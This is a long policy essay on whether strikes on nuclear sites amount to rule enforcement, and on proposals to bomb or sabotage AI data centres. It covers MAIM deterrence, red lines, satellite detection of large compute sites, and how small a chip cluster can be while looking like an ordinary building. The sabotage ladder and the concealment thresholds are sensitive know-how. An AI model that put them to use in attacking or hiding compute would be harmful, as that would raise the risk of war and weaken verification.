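Defending the 2026 attack on Iran at the UN, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, pointed to past UN resolutions that Iran had ignored, according to Malay Mail's *UN Security Council divided as US, Israel, Russia, China and Gulf States* (2026). That makes the attack sound like law enforcement. A strike enforces a rule only if three conditions hold:

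- A rule binds the target state.
- A body entitled to judge has found that the state broke the rule.
- The attacker has authority to use force in response.

A strike that fails this test may still be lawful, because a state can defend itself whether or not its enemy has broken a nuclear rule. But the attacking state is then acting for itself, and other states have less reason to see it as upholding a shared rule.

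### Who can authorise force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state, with two accepted exceptions. Article 51 allows a state to defend itself, or an ally that asks for help, and the Security Council can authorise force to restore peace. A strike can count as enforcement only if the Council authorises it. The authorising resolution needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members.

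The IAEA's board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, and must then report the breach to the UN Security Council, but it cannot authorise an attack.

| Attack | Binding rule | Finding of breach beforehand | Authority to use force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards | None | None |
| Iraq, air war of 1991 | The same | None on nuclear work | Yes, to free Kuwait |
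| Al Kibar, 2007 | The same | None until 2011 | None |
| Iran, 2025 | The same | IAEA board, the day before Israel attacked | None |
| Iran, 2026 | The same, plus disputed Security Council demands | The 2025 finding | None |

Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor most clearly fails to count as enforcement of a rule. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, adopted unanimously on 19 June, the UN Security Council noted that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear work and that the IAEA had found them "satisfactorily applied to date". The Council strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA. But it imposed no penalty and set up no way for Iraq to collect compensation.

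Syria had broken a binding rule by hiding its reactor, but the IAEA's board did not say so until almost four years after Israel's raid. Before the raid, Israel had taken its evidence to the US government rather than to the IAEA's inspectors.

In 1991 the UN Security Council had authorised the coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and nobody had yet found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement. Enforcement of the nuclear rules began after the ceasefire, when inspectors demolished Iraq's plants under Resolution 687. Of these attacks, the American missile strike of January 1993 came closest to enforcement, because it punished Iraq for obstructing those inspectors. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Council's earlier authorisation covered it.

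### What the IAEA board decided about Iran

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*). Israel attacked the next day. The board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), gives little support for reading the attack as punishment for the breach, though the timing suggests it.

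The breach was Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The agency traced these to a programme that ran until the early 2000s. The board was also concerned about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium, but did not call it a breach. It put off its formal report to the Security Council and backed a diplomatic solution, including the talks then under way between Iran and the United States. The three sites that American forces bombed ten days later were all declared and under safeguards, as Davenport points out.

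The board had still not sent the report a year later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which the board adopted in June by 21 votes to 3, said that Iran had not remedied the breach and again left open when the board would send the report. It also cited a 2006 Security Council resolution requiring Iran to suspend all enrichment and a 2010 resolution requiring it to comply fully with its safeguards agreement. Those demands had lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Western governments say they took effect again in September 2025, but Russia and China dispute this. Even if they were in force, they did not authorise an attack, and Iran was not known to be enriching uranium when the 2026 war began. By then, its clearest breach was refusing to let inspectors check its uranium stock.

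Neither attacker claimed to have the Council's permission. In a letter to the Council on 27 June 2025, the US Mission to the United Nations (2025) described the American strikes as collective self-defence.

### When self-defence can come first

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments, including the American one, also accept pre-emptive force against an imminent attack. The traditional standard for this comes from letters between Britain and the United States about the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a necessity that leaves "no choice of means", so a state has to try diplomacy first if there is time. According to the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, quoted in Middle East Eye, most international lawyers consider it untenable to use preventive force, meaning force against a threat that may mature later.

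Nuclear weapons make this standard dangerous to follow, because a state that waits for clear signs of an attack may not survive it. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), therefore prefers to ask whether the defender has reached its "last window of opportunity". Under this test, a state may strike if its enemy has irrevocably committed itself to attacking, has the means to do so, and will soon be impossible to stop.

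Schmitt's test, read strictly, rules out the 2025 strikes. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and American intelligence had reported in March that its leader had not authorised one. Schmitt thinks the nuclear threat justifies a looser reading. Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and Schmitt argues that the side making such threats should bear the risk that others take them literally. Being able to assemble a bomb soon might count as having the capability, since Iran could hide a finished one underground. Schmitt concludes that lawyers can reasonably argue the case either way. The strongest fact against Israel's case is that American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after it attacked.

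Reed Rubinstein, the US State Department's legal adviser, took a broader view in the department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), arguing that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack by a "rogue regime" may come before the regime has a weapon. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, had already objected to this kind of reasoning in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). He argues that if the threatened attack can lie at some indefinite point in the future, self-defence becomes almost the same as preventive war.

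The Osirak raid shows why Gill's objection is persuasive. Israel believed it could bomb the reactor safely only until the reactor started, which was years before Iraq could have had a bomb. The broader reading would therefore excuse a raid that every member of the Security Council condemned. The United States said at the time that a state's capacity to destroy its neighbour was not a sufficient reason to attack that state, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*.

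### The argument that the war had already begun

Another defence of the strikes largely avoids the problem of imminence. In Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany agree that preventive self-defence is unlawful, even against a state that has broken its nuclear obligations. But they think Israel and Iran were already at war in June 2025, because groups that Iran supported had been attacking Israel for 20 months and Iran itself had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024. On this view, Israel was escalating an existing war and did not have to show that a new attack was imminent.

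The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official legal paper, *Operation "Rising Lion"*, reprinted in JUSTICE (2026), describes the nuclear threat as imminent and existential. It adds that the ongoing conflict made a separate test of imminence unnecessary. Rubinstein's statement on the 2026 war drops imminence as a justification and relies on the ongoing conflict.

Critics reply that very little violence, perhaps the capture of a single soldier, is enough to create an armed conflict under the laws of war, so the existence of one cannot excuse every later attack. Just Security adds that both Iranian missile attacks in 2024 came after Israeli attacks, and that President Trump had declared the June 2025 war over. Schmitt accepts that Israel and Iran were already at war but thinks an attack on nuclear plants after a lull needed its own justification. Even Cohen and Shany find it difficult to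 say whether such a large escalation was proportionate.

The ongoing-war argument is more convincing for Israel in June 2025 than for the United States in February 2026, after eight months of ceasefire. In defending the 2026 war, Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* concedes that the changing American explanations are a weakness, and raises the question of what had changed since Trump declared the nuclear threat obliterated. If the ongoing-war argument succeeds, it makes the strikes acts of war rather than enforcement. It does not depend on whether Iran had broken any nuclear rule, and it would justify bombing an airfield as readily as an enrichment plant.

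### Could a strike be unlawful but excusable?

Gill considers whether states might tolerate some strikes without calling them lawful, and suggests Al Kibar as a possible example. To qualify, a strike would have to come when there was almost no chance of a negotiated settlement, and use no more force than the emergency required. Al Kibar fits the limit on force well, since Israel bombed one building and stopped. It is less clear that diplomacy was hopeless, because President Bush wanted to try it. Gill doubts that the 2025 campaign qualifies, since talks were continuing and the attackers also killed military leaders and scientists.

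Former UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, quoted by Iranians.Global, argued more generally that a government with good evidence for using preventive force should present it to the Security Council. If the Council refuses to act, he reasoned, there will by definition be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to consider force again later.

This is true of a threat that stays within reach, but less true of a programme that is moving underground, because an attacker that waits may lose its only chance to strike. Defenders of the strikes also point out that the UN had failed to deal with Iran for years. But neither attacker sought the Security Council's authorisation in 2026. Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton, in Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, argue that the United States and Israel could not have won nine votes even if no member had used a veto, which makes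 it hard to blame the veto for the lack of authorisation.

### From condemnation to division

The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike on Osirak in 1981, but it has not done so for any later strike on a nuclear facility. Governments said little about the 2007 strike on Al Kibar, which neither Israel nor Syria wanted to discuss. Gill warns against treating that silence as approval. A practice becomes customary law only if states accept it as lawful, and Israel had not offered a legal argument for them to accept.

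Governments were divided over the strikes in June 2025. Cohen and Shany record that Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned Israel's attack, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. French President Emmanuel Macron, however, said there was "no legality" in the American strikes, though he shared the aim of keeping Iran from a bomb. Russia, China and Pakistan proposed a Security Council resolution demanding an unconditional ceasefire, according to RTÉ's *Bombing of Iran marks 'perilous turn', Guterres tells UN Security Council* (2025).

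When the 2026 war began, Russia, China and Pakistan condemned the American and Israeli attack, but the UN Security Council's five European members did not condemn it outright, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). The leaders of Britain, France and Germany instead strongly condemned Iran's retaliation, Fortune (2026) reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned both the attack and the retaliation.

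On 11 March the Council voted 13–0, with Russia and China abstaining, to condemn Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan. A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting received only four votes, according to Global Issues' *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* (2026). Latvia said it agreed with the draft's aims but voted against it because Russia was itself waging war on Ukraine.

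These votes are poor evidence of what governments think the law is. In 1981 the United States joined in condemning Israel, but it can veto any resolution against itself. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told PassBlue that European governments were reluctant to criticise Washington because they needed its help with their own security, and that they had lost patience with Iran.

The strikes have probably not changed the law. A new rule would have to apply to every state, and Dannenbaum and Hamilton note that neither attacker has proposed one that others could also use. The political precedent is more worrying, because a powerful state with allies on the Security Council can now expect less condemnation for a preventive strike than Israel faced in 1981. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) warns that other states may follow this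 example.

### Do strikes discourage inspections?

In 1981 the Council called the Osirak raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. A state that accepts inspections reveals where its plants are and what they do, and it expects some security in return. If an enemy bombs those plants anyway, hiding the next one looks safer.

Iran's behaviour since June 2025 fits this claim. Its parliament drafted a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty but settled for the law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. President Masoud Pezeshkian told Macron that Iran had lost trust in the agency mainly because it had not condemned the attacks. But Grossi had condemned them, so the complaint may partly be a pretext. Iran was also obstructing inspectors long before the attacks. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections in November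 2025 in response to a critical resolution by the IAEA's board.

The longer record suggests that strikes do real but limited damage to the safeguards system. Safeguards did not collapse after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and well over a hundred states later accepted more intrusive inspections. Most of those states had no enemy likely to bomb their nuclear plants. Iraq, which did, stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but hid its weapons work from inspectors. The states most likely to be put off inspections are therefore the ones that most need inspecting.

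Supporters of the strikes answer that unpunished breaches do the same harm. CSIS sees the 2025 attacks as a condemnation of the treaty's failure to restrain Iran. Syria obstructed the IAEA for most of 17 years and faced no Council action, which supports the argument about unpunished breaches. North Korea expelled its inspectors and built nuclear weapons, and no one has attacked its nuclear sites.

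Both arguments can be right, because a state deciding whether to admit inspectors will compare its prospects with and without them. Force could encourage compliance if it fell only on states that broke the rules. But Israel bombed Osirak while Iraq's safeguards were in good order, and Israel and the United States bombed declared Iranian sites while negotiations were under way. To make inspections attractive again, the attackers would have to promise not to bomb a state that complies. Iranian law makes cooperation with inspectors depend on assurances that Iran's nuclear sites will be safe, and neither Israel nor the United States is known to have given any.

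## Who proposes striking AI data centres, and would the threat be believed?

Some of the people who propose bombing data centres want to enforce a worldwide ban on the most powerful AI. Others want to stop a rival from getting ahead, whether or not it breaks a rule. Both groups face the problem that the two leading AI states, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran.

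### Enforcing a ban or holding back a rival

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known proposal to strike AI data centres in a *Time* article in March 2023. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, to kill everyone if anyone builds it with today's methods. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and for governments to track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the countries in it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He accepted that this would carry some risk of nuclear war.

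In 2025, MIRI researchers published draft treaty terms that would let a member act against anyone developing superintelligence, including a state that had never joined. The terms would allow military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. MIRI researchers have also considered a world without a treaty, in which states use sabotage to hold each other back, but they think a negotiated halt would be safer.

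Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power will let another gain a decisive lead in AI or lose control of a superintelligence, so each will sabotage any project that risks either outcome. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their ladder of possible attacks starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary".

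Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has discussed strikes on China. The summary of his report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), recommends talks with China about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide range of tasks. It also recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. At an online event on 3 September, a week after the report came out, Stokes said the Pentagon and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, cites the South China Morning Post's account and quotes Stokes as writing that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions."

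Stokes asked Washington to study strikes, and acknowledged that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations with China. Summaries of the report soon blurred the difference between studying strikes and proposing them. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists the report as a proposal to attack. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, had already complained in the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that "irresponsible rhetoric" about bombing data centres was taking hold in capitals around the world.

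| Proposal | What would prompt an attack | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | A country outside the agreement builds a large cluster of AI chips | Keep anyone from training dangerous AI |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Any state or group is developing superintelligence | Enforce a ban that also binds the attacker |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | A state races for dominance or risks losing control of its AI | Keep any state from gaining a decisive lead |
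| Stokes, for CNAS, 2026 | China is about to reach AGI first | Keep China from getting there before the United States |

These aims affect how a rival would respond. Under Yudkowsky's ban or the MIRI treaty, China would have to give up something that the United States was giving up too. If the United States instead threatened to bomb China in order to reach AGI first, China would have to accept being the weaker power. It would then have less reason to comply and more reason to make the same threat in return.

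### What MAIM needs in order to deter

MAIM is supposed to work without anyone attacking. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage any race for superintelligence before it succeeds, none has much reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

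The threat can deter only if rivals can see the project, agree on what would provoke an attack, and are able and willing to damage the project badly. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that AI sabotage lacks four of them, including clear red lines and clear attribution of attacks, and that the other three are doubtful.

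A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project also differs from a threat of nuclear retaliation because the state making it would have to attack first, perhaps striking a rival that has attacked nobody. It is harder to believe that a government would launch such a preventive strike against a nuclear power than that it would retaliate after being attacked.

### Can rivals see the project?

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on AI developers is easy, because one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging service, would be enough to watch the projects at most companies. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall is less confident that foreign governments could detect an AGI project. Beall points out that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, whereas AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world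 already have.

The purpose of a large data centre is probably harder to establish than its location, because the same chips can train a dangerous new model or answer customers' questions. American analysts had similar difficulty establishing the purpose of Syria's reactor at Al Kibar. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to separate threatening projects from ordinary services. They also suggest, while admitting that the idea is speculative, that AI systems might examine a developer's code on site and report only whether it was breaking the rules, so that no human inspector would learn the developer's secrets.

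Even with good intelligence about the project, a government would have to predict what the AI will make possible. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. China would probably have months or years of warning. But many influential people there doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so they might see the American project clearly and still not consider it a threat.

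The United States might also misread China. A government that ordered strikes because of a mistranslated policy document would be acting on faulty intelligence, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* cites a February 2026 analysis by Kyle Chan of RAND, an American research institute, which found that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, notes that the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh could not see into China's defence sector, so neither finding rules out a secret military project. Stokes's report describes AGI as a rising priority in Beijing but not the goal that it is in Silicon Valley.

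AI can also add to the confusion. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Seizing it might not have led to war, despite the article's title, but the military did begin to act on a false report about another nuclear power. Judging what a foreign AI project is for would be harder than checking a ship's cargo.

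### Is there a red line?

AI improves in steps, whereas a missile launch is a single clear event. A state could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs without any one step being big enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Iran's enrichment programme posed the same difficulty, because no event like a reactor's start-up set a deadline for striking it.

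In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone writing as one of the paper's authors proposes a red line at the point where thousands of AI systems carry out AI research by themselves, each generation helping to build a better one. The commenter argues that this process, which the paper calls an intelligence recursion, would probably take months, so rivals could notice and disrupt it. But companies can hand over research to AI gradually, and someone would have to decide when the remaining human involvement is too small to matter. A limit on the number of chips in one place, or on the computing used in a training run, would be easier to check, though it might miss a project that found a more efficient method.

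Delaney suggests that a vague red line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Small attacks can also show where the line is. For example, China might start with a cyberattack and leave time to negotiate before escalating.

Sabotage deters only if the victim knows who attacked it and why. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but they also recommend sabotage that leaves few traces, arguing that training runs are unpredictable and often go wrong anyway. Secret sabotage like Stuxnet may delay a project, but it can't deter anyone who thinks the fault was an accident.

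### Could an attack do enough damage?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a determined state, which could rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or put chips underground. In a later review, Delaney gives the other side's argument that AI chips are currently concentrated in a few places, and that protecting them would cost money and take time, during which a rival could catch up.

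A rival might not have to destroy anything, because it could plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the owner afraid to use the model in its armed forces. It could also steal the weights, which another reply to Wildeford and Delaney counts as sabotage because theft narrows the gap between the two states. Stokes's report recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China develops it first. Theft is less provocative than bombing, but the thief needs enough chips to run the stolen model, and China has fewer than the United States.

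MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centres, like the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Delaney adds that people who favour MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the strictest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch their work and still have cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep model weights away from terrorists, and a company would struggle to let Chinese intelligence into its systems while keeping everyone else out.

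### Would anyone attack a nuclear-armed state?

The nuclear record offers the least support on this point. Even the strikes Washington considered but never ordered, on China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994, would have come before either country had tested a bomb. North Korea's conventional artillery alone was enough to make Washington hesitate.

Having nuclear weapons doesn't prevent every attack. Iran fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024, although Israel is widely believed to have a nuclear arsenal, and Ukraine has repeatedly bombed targets inside Russia. But Iran's missiles did limited damage, and Ukraine was already defending itself against invasion. Neither case is much like a peacetime attack on facilities that the target country considers essential to its economy and armed forces.

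Wildeford and Delaney point out that even a cyberattack could be risky. A 2018 American nuclear policy review suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Stokes thinks cyberattacks on AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Spoiling one training run would probably provoke a smaller response than disabling the power plants that supply several data centres and perhaps nearby towns. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want large data centres built far from cities.

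Some rough arithmetic shows what a government would have to believe before it attacked. Let D be the harm it expects if the rival's project succeeds, and r the amount by which an attack lowers the chance of that. Let W be the harm of a nuclear war, and e the chance that the attack leads to one. Leaving out all other costs, an attack makes sense only if:

r × D > e × W

Suppose China thinks an American project has a 40% chance of leading to American domination of China, and an attack would cut that to 30%, so r is 0.1. If China's leaders consider American domination as bad as nuclear war, they should attack only if they put the risk of nuclear war below 10%. If they consider it half as bad, the limit is 5%.

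The United States can make China's threat less believable by promising severe retaliation, which raises e, or by dispersing or protecting its chips, which lowers r. Wildeford and Delaney describe such a policy as a risky but possible alternative to accepting MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues hope states will see the value of staying vulnerable, but a government that thinks it can win the race has an obvious reason to protect its chips.

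The strongest reply is that governments will take enormous risks to survive. If China's leaders believed that a superintelligence would soon allow the United States to overthrow them, D would be as large as they could imagine. An American promise not to do so would be hard to trust, because nobody could hold the United States to its word once it had that much power. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that fear of a rival's new weapon led Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, to propose preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

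Still, the Soviet Union got its bomb and nobody attacked it. China also has a reason to wait that the Soviet Union's rivals did not have, since it may expect to stay close behind the United States by copying or stealing American advances. Its own nuclear weapons might also continue to protect it. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead of a country like China, partly because such countries can keep their nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. To justify an attack, China's leaders would have to believe both that their nuclear weapons were about to stop deterring the United States and that the United States would not use its own against them now. They might come to believe both, but only under great pressure.

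The United States would face a similar choice if China took the lead. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called bombing Chinese data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". That seems right while the evidence concerns what a data centre might do. Stokes's suggestion that agencies work out beforehand what evidence would be enough is more defensible, because a government that first considered the question in a crisis would probably answer it badly. But China would have to guess whether such planning was a precaution or a sign that the United States had already decided to strike.

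### How likely is the whole chain?

Delaney estimates the odds for the case in which the United States leads and China responds:

| Step | Chance if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
| China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

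Multiplying these gives about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25), though the numbers are one person's judgement. If the three steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of nearly 80% to make the whole chain more likely than not.

On this estimate, the chance of missile strikes on data centres is well below 25%, because the second step also includes cyberattacks, covert sabotage and the assassination of researchers, and Delaney expects China to prefer the milder methods. The 60% for that step still looks high, since it requires China to attack, succeed and delay the United States by half a year. Even Stuxnet did not stop Iran's output of enriched uranium from rising.

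The probability of the last step might be above 60% if China offered to stop as well. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, whereas a joint slowdown would give Washington something in return for backing down. A joint slowdown would need inspections that both sides trusted, which do not yet exist for AI.

Whether MAIM would be good depends on what would happen without it. People who think an unrestrained race will probably end in human extinction may accept a real risk of war to slow it down, while those who expect developers to learn to control superintelligence in time will see little reason to.

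### A small state that breaks a treaty

The danger of escalation is far smaller if the target country has no nuclear weapons and the great powers agree that it has broken a rule. In the arithmetic above, e would be close to zero, so even a modest benefit could justify an attack. Iraq after 1991 is the closest nuclear precedent, since the Security Council had imposed the rules and no nuclear power was willing to fight for Saddam Hussein.

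A strike of this kind could also count as enforcement if the Security Council authorised it, but only if none of the five permanent members wanted to protect the target. Yudkowsky's example is harder to count as enforcement because a country outside the agreement has not promised to obey it. Bombing that country would be a preventive strike unless the Council had first made the ban binding on all countries.

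Bombing might rarely be necessary against a small state. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking the chips and stopping smuggling. If the great powers agreed to cut off a small state's supply, that would limit what it could build. Foreign companies also own some of the data centres in smaller countries. The data centres that Iran bombed in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 belonged to Amazon. If the US government had wanted them closed, it could have started by ordering Amazon to switch them off.

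Strikes would matter most against a small state that had already collected the chips, ran them itself and ignored every other kind of pressure. Even then, attacking it could be dangerous if it had a nuclear-armed ally. If the United States or China broke the treaty, the other would again be threatening a nuclear power, though the two would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a breach.

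## Can AI compute be found, hit, dispersed or buried?

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Kahn (2026), *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war. Six months later Amazon still had no date for reopening the sites, but most of its customers had moved their work to other regions.

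### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its data centres into regions, each with several availability zones. These zones are separate data centres meant to take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once, a failure that standard recovery plans had not allowed for. Banks, payment services and delivery apps lost service.

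The first hit came at about 4:30 p.m. local time. AWS wrote on its status page that "objects" had struck a data centre and caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media, which reported that about 60 services were down. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that water from the firefighting did further damage. In Bahrain, a drone caused damage just by landing near the data centre.

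Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The US military runs some work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's AI model Claude, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any of that work.

Much of the software was running elsewhere long before anyone could repair the buildings. On 2 March the software company Red Hat told customers with systems in the UAE region to restore them from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe" (Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026)). AWS said that by September most customers had re-established their operations by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach (quoted in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026)).

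The sites themselves did much worse. In April a second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline. At the end of that month AWS expected recovery in the UAE to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one particular UAE zone. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

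This does not show how long a bombed data centre takes to repair in peacetime, because the fighting continued and Amazon had good reason not to rush new equipment into range of Iranian missiles. AI developers may also find it harder to move than Amazon's customers did. Each customer needed only a small part of a data centre, and Amazon had room for them elsewhere. A developer whose training run fills one of the world's largest sites would struggle to find another site that large standing empty.

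### Why large sites are easy to find

The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of capacity for computing equipment in November 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene has about 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

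A site of this size needs transmission lines, a large building plot and rows of outdoor cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. Epoch AI, a research group, finds candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and social media, then studies satellite pictures and building permits. When it does not know which chips a site holds, it can estimate the site's power from the visible cooling equipment. About 80% of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as an independent check because permits and company statements are not reliable enough alone.

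The method also works in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images, that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW of power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of compute.

A large site's location may not stay secret either. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt AI site under construction near an air base outside Abu Dhabi. The location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

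By September 2026, Epoch AI's public catalogue covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute (*AI data centers*). An attacker could therefore start with a free target list far better than the one the coalition had for Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991. But the other 56% is harder to locate because much of it is probably in smaller data centres.

The biggest sites are also becoming easier to spot. Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and developers have built a working data centre on empty land in under two years. An attacker who missed the early construction work would therefore have less time to react than Israel had at Osirak, a reactor that France agreed to sell six years before the raid.

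### Hiding chips in ordinary buildings

After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, whose first phase is Stargate UAE. Reuters' sources expect the later phases to become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site. That would give an attacker more targets, but each would probably still be large enough to find. A state that wanted to hide its chips would need much smaller sites.

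*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a cluster must be to look like an ordinary building. The table gives its findings for sites whose owners make no special effort to hide them.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What someone outside could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
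| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres |
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Many times more cooling equipment, and difficult to conceal even with effort |

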